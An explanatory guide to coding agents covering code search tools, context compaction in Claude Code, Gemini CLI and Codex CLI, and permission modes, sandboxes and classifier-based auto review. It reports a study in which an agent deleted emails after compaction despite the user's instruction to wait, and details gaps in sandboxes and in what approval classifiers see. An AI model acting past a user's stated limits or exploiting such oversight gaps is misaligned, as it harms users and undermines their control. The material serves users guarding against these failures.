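The least settled question is how much an index helps in very large private projects. NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval* reports Vinay Perneti's argument that an index helps most in these projects because models have not seen the code in training. Perneti works for Augment Code, whose product indexes repositories in advance. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* supports this argument with a benchmark in which extra code-search tools lowered agents' scores slightly (by 0.080) in projects under 400,000 lines but raised them by 0.259 in projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines. Sourcegraph sells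 code search, so the exact size of the gain needs independent confirmation, but the pattern agrees with Cursor's larger effect in projects of 1,000 files or more.

### Language servers and repository maps

A language server is a program that analyses code as a structure of functions, classes and variables. Code editors use it for commands such as "go to definition" and "find all references". *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks where a project defines the function `getUser`. Text search returns every line that mentions the name, while a language server returns the location of the definition.

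Some agents can use the same lookups. Bui's agent OpenDev has one tool that finds a symbol's definition and another that finds references to it. For these lookups in Claude Code, the user has to install a plugin and the server program for each language. Anthropic calls this one of the most valuable investments for projects in several languages, because text search can lead the model to the wrong function when two have the same name. But NeuronFeed also reports that Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told Ars Technica that semantic code-navigation tools had brought no measurable gain in evaluations.

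A small experiment may explain how both can be true. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) first asked Claude models to name the files to change for six bug reports about requests, a Python library. The reports usually named the relevant function, which made text search easy. With only the language server, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens than with text search, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. The weaker Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer, because with text search it spent many turns working through irrelevant matches.

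Xu then asked the models to list every place that calls a given function. When Opus used text search, 76% of the places it listed were real calls, and when it used the language server, all of them were. But with either tool, Opus found only about two thirds of the real calls. Xu attributes this to the agent not being thorough enough, which a better search tool cannot fix.

The language server helped more when the function's name was less distinctive. In hono, a web framework, only 7% of the text-search results for `parseAccept` were correct, and the server helped a great deal. For `decodeBase64`, text search returned no false matches and the server added nothing. Xu tested only five or six functions per project, but the pattern makes sense because a common name produces many false matches.

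Language servers can also miss places where a name appears. Before it has indexed a project, a server can return one reference when there are 14, without warning the agent. Servers also leave out names in comments and strings, which a rename may have to change. On six multi-file renames, text search succeeded every time, while the language server succeeded 67% of the time when it returned only locations and 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines.

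Aider, an open-source terminal agent, gives the model a map of the repository instead. A parser extracts the names and signatures (inputs and output) of functions and classes. Aider then ranks them by how many others refer to them, giving more weight to references from important ones, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages. It adds the highest-ranked entries to the prompt until it reaches a token limit. The model can see from the map that `notify` exists without searching, but the map might omit a rarely used file such as `jobs/nudge.py`. Aider has published no before-and-after measurements of the map's effect, according to Xu.

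Giving an agent more information about the code's structure does not always improve its search. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (June 2026) tested LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code's connections, on SWE-bench Lite. LocAgent scored 59.5%, 23.7 points behind an agent that relied on text search. In a pilot with 20 tasks, agents with an optional tool for looking up function calls mostly used text search instead. The study's solution is to add short comments to the code that name related functions, so that an ordinary text search finds them.

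### How the methods compare

The simplest alternative is for the user to name the files. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, users do this by typing `@` before the path of a file or folder in their request.

| Method | Freshness | Cost | Privacy | When the code uses different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Always current | No setup, but repeated searches and reads use tokens | No index to upload | The model must guess the right word or follow calls |
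| Embedding index | As current as its last update | Building and updating the index | A hosted index puts data about the code on a vendor's server | Strongest here, because it compares meanings |
| Repository map | As current as its last rebuild | A block of tokens in the prompt | The map can stay on the user's machine until it goes into the prompt | Shows the model the real names, if they rank high enough |
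| Language server | Current once it has indexed the project | Setup for each language | Runs on the user's machine | Follows connections regardless of wording, but needs a starting point |
| Files the user names | Always current | The user's time | No index to upload | The user already knows the right file |

The privacy column covers only the search method. Whatever the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the user's own machine.

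### Does tidy code make the search easier?

Tidy code should be easier to search because it has clearer names and smaller functions. Trivedi and Schmitt tested this with six pairs of repositories in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026). The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but SonarQube, a code-checking program, reported far fewer faults in one. In three pairs an agent had made clean code messier, and in the other three an agent had cleaned up messy code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs.

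Code cleanliness made almost no difference to the agent's success. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already read and edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret such returns as signs of uncertainty about an earlier edit. However, the agent opened 3.2% more files on the cleaner code.

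The effect of clean code depended heavily on the type of task. When a task crossed several modules, the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the clean version than on the messy one and returned to edited files about half as often. When the work centred on one complicated function, token use hardly changed, because the cleanup had spread the function's logic across more places the agent had to read. In one task, the messy code handled every type of instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version split them into named helpers, which the agent could find by text search, and input tokens fell by 35%.

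Results varied widely around the average. The clean version used fewer input tokens on 16 of the 27 main tasks and more on the other 11, and the most expensive of ten identical runs typically cost about 2.5 times as much as the cheapest. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they built the repositories and tasks themselves. Their results support tidying code that agents often work on across several modules, mainly to save money.

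### How many files agents open for each file they change

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured how widely agents search. Their September study covers 14,922 runs on 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, using three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code. They divided the number of different files the agent read or edited by the number of files in its final change. An agent that opened 20 files and changed four would have a ratio of 5.

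The models clearly differed in how many files they opened for each file they changed, though the study gives no single average. Among successful runs, the ratio was close to 1 (between 0.8 and 1.25) in 34% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 9% of Haiku 4.5's. In about 80% of Qwen's successful runs, the agent opened more than twice as many files as it changed. Each model solved a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

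For Opus's successful runs, the statistical test found no difference in the ratio among the five benchmarks. Across all runs, the ratio had only a weak association with success for the Claude models and almost none for Qwen. A user therefore can't judge a search by the number of files alone. Opening one file may be enough for a spelling fix, but would be worrying if the agent had changed a function that a dozen other files call.

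### Signs that the agent missed a file

If the agent misses an existing helper function, it may write a duplicate. In the booking service, it might add a function that formats dates for emails when `core/messaging.py` already has one under another name. The duplicate can pass every test, so reviewers can check the diff for new functions that do something familiar. Searching the codebase for an operation the new function uses, such as the date-formatting call, is more likely to find the original than searching for the new function's name.

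The agent may also edit the wrong one of two similar files. Sourcegraph describes this as a common failure in large projects, where many parts of the code use the same names. A typical sign is that the change looks reasonable but the application behaves as before, because it runs the other file.

A caller that the agent never opened is harder to notice because the diff does not show it. In one of Valente's tests, Ark renamed a function and updated its definition and the visible test, but missed another module that used the old name. The visible tests passed, but a hidden test failed. The user can catch this by searching for the name of each changed function and checking whether the agent opened the files in the results. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* also found the opposite mistake, where agents stopped at the line that calls a function and did not read the function itself.

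### What the user can do

Users can help the agent most by naming a starting point in the request, such as a file, a function or the exact error message. The results of Xue and colleagues suggest that even one distinctive name from the code can help a text search. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents with both an index and a local copy of the code skipped the index whenever the bug report mentioned specific files, until the tester required them to use it.

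In a large repository, Anthropic recommends starting Claude Code in the folder relevant to the task and excluding generated files and third-party code from its searches. If the folder names aren't descriptive, it suggests adding a short file with a one-line description of each top-level folder. In other projects, the ETH Zurich results suggest that such an overview isn't worth the tokens it uses. For a broad search, the user can have a subagent explore and report back.

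The user can also ask for a list of the files that the agent has read before it edits anything. The session log can confirm the list. The most useful part of the answer is often the files that the agent found but did not open, so a good request asks for those too:

```
Some customers get two reminder emails. Start from notify() in
core/messaging.py. Before editing, list every file that calls it,
and mark the ones you have not opened.
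```

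## What is lost when the context window fills

Most of the text in an agent's context window comes from tool calls and their results. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the open model GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks. Tool results, such as file contents and test output, took up 56% of the tokens. The calls themselves, which can contain whole files that the agent writes, took up another 28%.

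The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a session has reached this point:

| Contents of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions and instruction files | 10,000 |
| 25 files of 4,000 tokens each | 100,000 |
| Test output | 40,000 |
| The agent's replies | 10,000 |
| Total | 160,000 |

The total is 80% of a 200,000-token window. If the user compacts the session now, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary and rereads five of the files. It keeps only what the summary includes about the other twenty.

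The same session fills 16% of a 1-million-token window, so the agent can continue with every file still in context. If the session continued in the same proportions, Claude Code would compact at about 967,000 tokens, after roughly 160 files, and would still reread only five of them. A larger window therefore makes compaction less frequent but increases how much is removed each time.

### Why a larger window does not end the problem

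Even with caching, resending a full window with every call is expensive. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) lists an October 2026 price of $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Not counting new input or output, 100 calls at that rate cost about $18 with 900,000 tokens in the window and about $2 with 100,000. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, most of its models cost no more per token for long prompts, but Haiku 5.5 costs more per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

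Busch and colleagues also measured the difference in full sessions. Each session put 34 programming exercises and six or seven multi-step scientific problems into one chat of 101 to 115 turns. With its default window, Claude Code never compacted. The context grew to as much as 277,000 tokens, and a session cost $9.35 on average. With the window set to 200,000 tokens, Claude Code compacted once per session and the cost fell to $7.31. Its success rate was identical in all three sessions.

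By contrast, a customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* says its agent used fewer tokens overall after the window was raised from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens. This is plausible for work that keeps returning to the same material, since an agent has to reread files after each compaction, but the customer gives no figures for the reduction.

It is less clear that current models work worse with a long context. Anthropic tells users that quality drops when the window fills. Busch and colleagues tested this by running seven models twice, once with tools for shortening their own context and once with a context that grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. Six of the seven recalled every planted fact with the long context. Opus 5.5 solved all 80 scientific steps with the long context and 77 with the shorter one.

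On harder sessions, built from real repositories and difficult terminal tasks, the results were mixed. Opus 5.5 solved 35 of 51 items with the long context and 39 when it managed its context. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 34 to 37, but Fable 5.1 fell from 35 to 31. With only three sessions per setting, differences of this size could be due to chance. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GLM 5.1 completed 49.8% of terminal tasks with its full context and 54.3% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but the margins of error overlap. At present, cost is a better-supported reason than accuracy to keep the context short.

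### How Claude Code compacts a session

Claude Code's documentation for November 2026, together with an earlier copy from May, describes the process as follows:

1. The conversation reaches the threshold. This is about 967,000 tokens by default for models with a built-in 1-million-token window, which include the Fable models, Sonnet 5 and later, and Opus 4.7 and later. With a 200,000-token window, Busch and colleagues saw version 2.1.301 compact at about 168,000.
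2. The model writes a structured summary. It covers the user's requests, important technical ideas, the files examined or changed (with some code), errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks and the current work.
3. The harness replaces the conversation with the summary. Full tool output and the model's intermediate reasoning are gone from the context.
4. The harness reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk.
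5. The harness looks at the files that the agent has read or edited in the session and reads up to five of them again, choosing those modified most recently. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, only its path returns, and the terminal shows "Referenced file" instead of "Read".

The last step favours files the agent has changed over files it has only read. In the booking service from the previous section, the agent read `jobs/nudge.py` to find out why customers received two emails. If it then edited five other files, the text of `jobs/nudge.py` would not be restored. `core/messaging.py` would not be restored either, even if the agent had just edited it, because its 3,000 lines are well over the limit. The model could read either file again, but only if the summary or the next request gave it a reason to.

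After compaction, subfolder instructions and path-specific rules don't return to the context until the agent next works with a matching file, so it could plan a change to refunds without the payments team's rules in its context. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must survive compaction into the project's main CLAUDE.md, or removing its path restriction.

Skills the agent has already used come back shortened. In the May copy, Anthropic gives a limit of 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total. The harness keeps the start of a long skill and drops the oldest skills first, so a release procedure could lose a critical step at its end.

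### Gemini CLI and Codex CLI

All three tools summarise old history at a token threshold, but they keep different parts of it word for word.

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex CLI 0.163.0 | Gemini CLI (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trigger | About 967,000 tokens on models with a 1-million-token window | 170,000 to 190,000 tokens in tests | Half the window, or about 524,000 tokens |
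| Text that stays exact | Up to five files, which it reads again | The latest user messages, up to a limit | The last 30% of the conversation, minus some old tool output |
| Treatment of the rest | A structured summary | Compaction on OpenAI's servers | A structured summary, which the model then checks |

The figures for Codex CLI come from Busch and colleagues. Keeping the user's messages is sensible because they contain the requirements and corrections that the agent cannot recover from the code. Because of the limit, a long session can still lose early messages. Compaction runs on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders cannot inspect it in the published source code.

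When Gemini CLI compresses a conversation, it keeps roughly the newest 50,000 tokens of tool output and moves older output to temporary files, leaving short placeholders, according to *Gemini CLI context compression*, an analysis by the GitHub user sam-saffron-jarvis. The model then summarises the oldest 70% of the conversation under headings such as the goal, the user's constraints, changes to files and the current plan. Google's *Gemini CLI core* describes this compression as "designed to be lossless in terms of the information conveyed", but the source code does not support so strong a description.

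At the default threshold, that means condensing more than 350,000 tokens into a short document, from which nobody could reconstruct the original files and test results. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave out "irrelevant conversational filler", so the model has to judge what is relevant. Because the first summary can lose information, Gemini CLI makes a second call to check whether it omitted any technical details, file paths or constraints. This check probably catches some mistakes.

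Google's wording is best read as an aim, because neither its page nor the analysis measures how much survives. The temporary files preserve the full text of the tool output they contain, but the model must open them to use it. Gemini CLI has also changed since March. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a September study of eleven agents' source code, describes a newer service that keeps each file in full, in part, as a summary or not at all.

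### What happens to the agent's work after a summary

A good summary can preserve the facts and still leave the agent unsure of where it was in the task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. The agent can look up most lost information again, which helps to separate the effects of losing facts from those of losing its place. The open model MiniMax-M3 attempted 168 tasks twice under each method, with compaction at only 4,096 tokens. In the table, OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose summary prompt Min and colleagues borrowed.

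| Method | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| Dropping the oldest turns | 63.7% | 53.0% | 74.4% |
| Summary with OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| Summary with an improved prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |

With OpenClaw's prompt, the share of tasks solved at least once fell by about 11 points, while the share solved in both runs fell by about 18 points. The agent could still solve many of the tasks, but not consistently. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern with three runs per task. One successful session after compaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

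To see how compaction changed the agent's behaviour, Min and colleagues then restored the state of the applications at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either its recent history intact or the new summary. At the first action, the summary led to about one extra blocked or failed action for every nine continuations. The agent also repeated calls more often with the summary, especially from the second action on.

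A separate test, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, put the agent at the point where successful work should end. The agent stopped in 66.6% of samples when it had the full history and in 44.6% when it had a summary. This suggests that an agent may keep editing finished code after compaction because the summary doesn't make clear that the work is done.

The wording of the summary prompt made a large difference. Min and colleagues generated several summaries at the same compaction points and ran the agent from each one. They then had a model compare the summaries that led to fewer errors with those that led to more, and revise the prompt accordingly. Another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, had a success rate of 84.5% with the revised prompt, compared with 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt and 82.7% with the full history.

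A limit of 4,096 tokens is far below that of any commercial coding agent, and AppWorld does not test changes to a code repository. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how much performance would fall in a typical Claude Code session. The extra failures and repetition are more likely to carry over to coding agents, which also rely on recent results to choose their next step.

### Instructions that disappear

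Users often add conditions during a session, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but to wait for permission before deleting them. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions in response to a neutral message such as "continue". In 28 of those, the compaction summary had omitted the condition.

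When Wang and colleagues repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. Repeating an instruction helps, but it is not a safe way to prevent an action the user cannot undo.

In a broader test with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such conditions on average. Results were similar in coding sessions, where Wang and colleagues took 126 conditions from GitHub issues that were already part of real agents' tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6%. The methods did much better on shorter conversations, keeping up to about 90% of conditions at 10,000 tokens in one set of tests.

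Busch and colleagues got a much better result with commercial tools and current models. They planted facts in long sessions, including some that existed only in the conversation because the test deleted the file that contained them. Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenCode and their own agent together lost only one of these facts. In the main sessions, every tool followed the standing instructions in every reply.

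The models probably account for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models, and the one commercial model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, kept from 6.7% to 98% of conditions depending on the type of conversation. The instructions also differed, because Busch and colleagues asked for a fixed line at the end of every reply, so each reply contained a reminder. A condition that the user states once and that matters only much later is easier to lose. Busch and colleagues' results are encouraging for simple facts but do not show that models reliably keep such conditions.

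### Alternatives to summarising at a fixed limit

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an agent needs a summary at all. Their method, CliffCompaction, deletes text without rewriting it. It works like this:

- It keeps the system prompt, the original task and the most recent turns.
- It deletes older tool results of more than 500 characters and keeps shorter ones.
- It reduces each older tool call to a brief record, such as the tool's name and the path of the file.
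- It cuts each piece of the agent's older reasoning to 300 characters.
- At the next compaction, it discards the previous shortened history, so it never condenses the same text twice.

If the agent needs a file again, it can use the brief record to find which one to open. Nguyen and colleagues argue that keeping a brief record is safer than keeping a mostly correct summary, which can leave the model with no sign that it should check the original.

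The most relevant test used Claude Code with the open model GLM 5.3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With contexts that peaked at about 45,000 tokens on average, CliffCompaction completed 76.7% of tasks and Claude Code's own compaction completed 71.0%. Claude Code completed 73.0% at its usual 200,000-token setting. Results varied by 1.4 to 3.7 points between runs, so CliffCompaction's advantage is suggestive but not large.

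The choice of method mattered less on the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, where four methods finished within 2.6 points of one another for each of two models. Costs differed more clearly. For Kimi K2.7, CliffCompaction cost 21% less than keeping the full history, and summaries cost 23% less. A sliding window, which keeps removing the oldest turns, cost 9% more because each removal invalidates the cache.

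Busch and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues, in which agents that replaced old tool output with placeholders solved as many tasks as agents that summarised it, at half the cost. Some tools already have this option. According to Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenCode can replace all but the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output before it writes a summary, but Busch and colleagues found this setting off by default in version 1.19.3.

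These tests favour deletion in one respect, because a benchmark task usually consists of a single request and CliffCompaction always keeps the first request. A real user might add an important condition an hour later, and after two compactions that text would no longer be in the context.

The other option is to let the model decide when to compact. Busch and colleagues gave their agent, CTXAgent, one tool for replacing finished work with a summary and another for replacing individual tool results with short notes. In one paragraph of guidance, they told the model to compact between tasks and not after every step. The table shows the average results for Opus 5.5 over three sessions.

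| Setting | Largest context | Compactions per session | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default window | 277,000 | 0 | 98% | $9.35 |
| Claude Code, 200,000-token window | 169,000 | 1 | 98% | $7.31 |
| CTXAgent | 80,000 | 3 to 4 | 97% | $4.80 |

Opus 5.5 always compacted after finishing an exercise or problem, and its summaries were only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. Other models used the tools less well. Haiku 5.5 never compacted in the main sessions, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote such long summaries that CTXAgent cost 16% more than Codex CLI with a 200,000-token window. The study is small, and the savings depend on the model. Its most useful idea for users is to compact when one part of a job is complete, which anyone can do by hand.

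### Choosing what to keep

Users can often do better than the automatic process because they know what comes next. The commands in the table are for Claude Code.

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with `/clear` | The next task is unrelated | The agent loses the whole conversation |
| Run `/compact` with a stated focus | One part of a task is finished and the next depends on it | Details outside the focus may disappear |
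| Compact earlier, for example with `/autocompact 300k` | Long sessions are becoming expensive | Compaction happens more often |
| Keep a progress file | The work will take several sessions or involves many decisions | The file can become out of date |
| Send reading to a subagent | The agent must search many files for a short answer | The main agent sees only the report |

Anthropic calls `/clear` the most effective way to improve quality and reduce cost. It removes the conversation but leaves the project's files and CLAUDE.md in place. It is a poor choice halfway through fixing a difficult bug, because the conversation may be the only record of what the agent has tried.

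In that case, a focused `/compact` is better. For the booking service, the user could type:

```
/compact Keep the cause of the duplicate emails, the fix that
failed and why, and my instruction not to delete jobs/nudge.py.
```

The `/autocompact` command accepts values from 100,000 to 1 million tokens and, in recent versions, saves the setting for the current model. It suits users with large windows who would otherwise pay to resend hundreds of thousands of tokens on every call. To shorten only part of a session, the user can run `/rewind`, select a message and summarise everything before or after it. Gemini CLI's manual command is `/compress`, and its `compressionThreshold` setting controls what share of the window must fill before compression runs automatically.

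### Writing a progress file

A progress file is an ordinary text file in which the agent or the user records the state of the work. Compaction does not alter it because it is on disk. It is most useful for information that the agent cannot get by reading the code again, such as the reason for a decision or a fix that failed:

```
Goal: customers get one reminder email, not two.
Cause: send_reminders.py and nudge.py both run every night.
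Decision: remove nudge.py from config/schedule.yml.
Tried: a duplicate check in send_reminders.py. It failed because
  nudge.py calls notify() directly.
Next: find out whether any other program uses nudge.py.
Condition: do not delete nudge.py until I confirm.
```

The last line is there because of the results on lost conditions. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracted the user's conditions, stored them apart from the summary and added them back after compaction. More than 90% survived in each of their three main scenarios. A progress file applies the same idea by hand, but it works only if the agent reads it. The user should ask the agent to update the file before compaction and read it afterwards, or put these instructions in the project's main instruction file.

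The file needs checking too. If the agent writes that the tests passed when it had run only half of them, every later session will start from that mistake. Short entries that name a file, command or test are the easiest to verify.

### Sending the reading to a subagent

A subagent reads files in its own context window and returns only a report, so the main agent gets the conclusion without the text of the files. Anthropic shows a simulated session in which a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. The reading still uses tokens, since the subagent processes every file and loads its own instructions.

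A subagent starts without the main conversation. In the May 2026 version of Claude Code, the general-purpose subagent loaded CLAUDE.md, but the built-in subagents for exploring and planning did not. A condition the user set earlier in the conversation reaches the subagent only if the main agent includes it in the task description.

The main agent cannot check a subagent's report without going back to the files. If a subagent reports that two files call `notify()` but missed a third, the main agent has no sign of the error and could change the function in a way that breaks the third file. Asking the subagent for its search command, file paths and line numbers lets the main agent repeat the search, which uses far fewer tokens than opening every file.

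Subagents work best for questions with short answers, such as where a project sets its session timeout. If the main agent is going to edit a file, it needs the exact text and should read the file itself.

### Signs that something important has gone

Claude Code displays "Conversation compacted" when it replaces the history, but it does not list what the summary left out. The user has to notice the effects:

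- **A repeated fix.** The agent tries a change that has already failed, often with the same explanation.
- **A reversed decision.** It returns to a library, design or naming rule that the user has rejected.
- **A forgotten condition.** It starts an action that the user told it to postpone.
- **Repeated reading.** It opens the same files or runs the same searches again. One rereading after compaction is normal, but a long series suggests that it has lost its place.
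- **Edits that do not match.** It tries to replace lines that are no longer in the file, or uses a function name from before a rename.
- **Work that does not end.** It continues to change code after the tests pass and the task is complete.

An agent can make any of these mistakes without compaction, so the user should first scroll back and look for the compaction message. If compaction did occur, the user should stop the agent and give it the missing fact and the file or test that confirms it. Telling the agent only to "remember what we decided" will not help, because the decision may no longer be in its context.

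Before a long task continues, the user can also ask the agent to list its goal, the decisions so far, the failed attempts and any conditions. A wrong or missing item is much easier to correct at that point than after the agent has edited another ten files. If several items are wrong, starting a new session from a corrected progress file is usually better than adding corrections to a poor summary.

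## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

A condition that the user types into the conversation can disappear when the harness compacts that conversation. Permission settings are safer because the harness keeps them outside the conversation and applies them to each tool call as it arrives.

To fix the duplicate emails in the booking service, the agent might edit `config/schedule.yml`, run the tests, install a missing package, delete `jobs/nudge.py` and push (upload) the result to the team's shared repository. The user can approve each step, list some commands that the agent may run without asking, confine commands to part of the machine, leave most decisions to a second model, or turn the checks off. The commercial tools combine several of these options, and their defaults differ.

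### Approving every action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness waits for the user to approve or refuse most calls that edit a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The user often knows something that no setting records, for example that the database named in a test file is really the live one, and can refuse the call before it does damage.

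The drawback of this mode is that users can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, points out.

Frequent prompts also wear down people's attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve most requests, which are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

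CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for this, because a diff doesn't show which commands the agent ran.

### Allowing some commands in advance

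An allow rule removes the prompt for a command that the user already trusts. Claude Code also has ask rules, which bring up a prompt even in auto mode, and deny rules, which block a call in every mode. For the booking service, a settings file might contain:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(pytest tests/test_reminders.py)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(./deploy.sh*)"]
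  }
}
```

The "Bash" tool runs shell commands. With these rules, the agent can run one test file without asking, needs approval to push, and cannot run the deployment script. The harness compares each rule with the command as written, so a rule covers only the commands its author thought of.

The usual mistake is writing an allow rule that is too broad. A Python program can do almost anything on the machine, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` removes most of the protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code users in the terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI.

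### Running commands in a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach once it runs. The operating system enforces the limits, so they still apply if the user approves a command by mistake.

Codex CLI uses a sandbox by default. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a workspace made up of the current folder and the machine's temporary folders, where the agent can edit files and run commands without asking. The agent has no network access and must ask before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same kind of user-controlled file and network limits in November.

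Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the user turns it on with `/sandbox`. It lets shell commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Network connections go through a program that checks each address against a list, which starts empty.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes some limits of the sandbox. A sandboxed command can read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, unless the user blocks access to those files. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file and web tools and any hooks run outside it. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

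Users who want fewer prompts but no second model can combine Manual mode with a sandbox where commands run automatically, one of the setups Anthropic lists. The main drawback is upkeep, because each new need, such as downloading a package, may require another exception. A sandbox also does not block bad edits inside its limits, so an agent that can write to the project folder can overwrite work the user has not yet committed to Git.

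Users can also choose a third-party sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a Linux environment with access only to the folders and hosts the user allows.

### Leaving the decision to a second model

Claude Code's auto mode passes many decisions to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's documentation for November 2026 describes the process roughly like this:

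1. The harness applies the user's own rules. It sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit any program, so those commands still go to the classifier.
2. It approves reading, and also edits to files in the working folder. Protected files, such as Git's records and Claude Code's own settings, are an exception. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the folder, the harness asks the user.
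3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the model receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The user sees a notice and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and commands that download and run code or discard uncommitted changes. They allow the agent to install packages the project already lists and to make read-only web requests. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had at least one blocked action, according to Anthropic's August article.

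The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken one could lead it to approve a bad action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, which might include hostile text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that, as a result, if the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

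The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation. If the user types "don't push", it blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. But it looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it covers only requests to go beyond the sandbox and a few other calls that need approval. As of June 2026, these requests went to the user by default. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

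Auto-review does not check commands that stay inside the sandbox, so a mistaken deletion in the project folder may go unreviewed. Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands wherever they act, but unless the user has turned on the sandbox, nothing limits the damage from a harmful command it approves.

### Skipping the checks

Claude Code and Codex CLI both have a mode that removes almost all approval prompts and safety checks. It saves time and can be reasonable in a disposable container or virtual machine (a sealed-off system within the computer) that holds nothing of value. Anthropic says to use Claude Code's version only in such an environment, without internet access, and warns that it does not protect against hostile instructions or unintended actions.

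Many people use it more widely than that advice suggests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this is partly because frequent prompts frustrate users, who then switch to full access. A stricter default can therefore make some users less safe, which is the best argument for an automatic check that is imperfect but rarely interrupts.

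### What each tool does by default

| Tool | At the start of a session | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.283 and later | Auto mode in interactive terminal sessions | Off |
| Codex CLI (June 2026) | Works freely in the workspace and asks the user before going further | On, with no network access |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before using tools that change something | A separate setting |
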